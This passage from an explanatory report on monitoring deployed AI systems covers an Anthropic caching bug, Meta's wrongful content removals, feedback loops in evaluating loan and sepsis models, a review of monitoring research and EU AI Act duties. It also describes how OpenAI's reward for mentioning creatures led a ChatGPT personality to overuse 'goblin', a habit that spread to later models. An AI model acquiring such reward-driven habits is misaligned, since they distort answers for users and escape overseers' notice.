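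That bug did have an effect outside the quality tests. Each time it erased old reasoning, the service had to reprocess text it would otherwise have reused, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. An insurer that logs the processing cost per claim might notice such a fault before its decisions looked different. Anthropic has since said that it will test every prompt change on each model, release riskier changes gradually and have more employees use the same version as customers.

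Another case from 2026 is harmless but shows why it helps to break down the totals. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The rise did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the first link to the cause only after another rise with GPT-5.4 some months later. A "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

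The habit came from training that personality with a reward that tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. It then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, which shows how a fault diagnosed late can carry over into the next version.

### Wrongful removals at Meta

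In content moderation, as in claims screening, software flags a small share of a very large number of cases. Meta removed less than 1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram for breaking its rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals in that quarter at less than 0.1% of all content. In the following quarter, Meta's rate of mistakes stayed consistent, except that the number of false positives more than doubled.

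This needn't mean that the software got worse. Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes that if moderators act on more content, they make more mistakes even at the same precision. Likewise, if the precision of the sepsis alerts held steady, false alarms still rose by 43%.

Meta's rounded percentages can't show whether the rate of wrongful removals changed. If it rose from 0.01% to 0.02% of 100 billion posts, Meta would wrongly remove 10 million more posts and could still truthfully report a figure below 0.1%.

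### When acting on flags changes the data

When people act on a model's output, they change the outcomes later used to evaluate it. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that these outcomes can change even if the people the model assesses are the same as before. The share of cases it flags then stays constant, but its precision and error rates can change.

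In one of their simulated examples, a model predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without the loan and an 81% chance with it. If lenders approve 30% of these applicants, a prediction that they won't become homeowners is right about 55% of the time. If lenders later approve 90%, the same prediction is right only 24% of the time. The researchers suggest judging such a model by what would have happened without the intervention.

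The insurer could misread its own figures in the same way. Suppose a handler phones everyone whose claim the agent flagged, and 15 of the 40 people a day with bad claims withdraw them. If the software records the flags on those 15 claims as unconfirmed, measured precision drops from 50% to 31%, even though the agent is catching the same claims. The insurer should therefore record whether each claim deserved a flag as filed, whatever the policyholder did next.

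Acting on alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 sepsis validation, a patient counted as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ failure and staff had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

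Training can reinforce these effects. OpenAI used some of its models' own answers as training examples, including some that mentioned goblins, so each round of training could strengthen the habit. A claims agent that learns from past decisions could also repeat its own mistakes. If it flagged honest claims from a certain postcode and nobody corrected the flags, they become training examples for the next version. Blind reviews of randomly chosen claims provide answers that the agent has not influenced.

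### What published monitoring methods track

Nurses, users or testers raised most of these problems before any automatic monitor did. These cases may make monitors look worse than they are, since companies have more reason to explain a failure that customers noticed than one they caught in time. But published work on monitoring pays little attention to human reports. Of the 136 publications that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 45 aim to detect declining performance, 12 to diagnose a problem and only four to include human feedback. Just one aims to prevent alert fatigue, the problem that led Michigan to switch off its alerts.

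Shifts in the input data and the model's performance are among the most commonly monitored aspects in these publications. Input shifts make up 26% of the monitored aspects in blogs, company papers and similar sources, and 18% in the academic literature. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a common way to detect them. Only one publication covers tracking the system's business value or how much people use it. The review counts what authors propose or describe, so it can't show how many operators monitor these aspects in practice.

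### Legal duties to monitor

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them and tell the provider about serious incidents. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for those built into regulated products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

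The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An agent that screens home insurance claims probably falls outside these categories. Since May 2021, separate EU rules have required makers of medical devices, including software that counts as a device, to monitor their products after sale. US bank regulators have asked banks to monitor their models since at least 2011, through guidance rather than legislation. None of these rules limits how far a flag rate may move, so operators have to choose their own limits.
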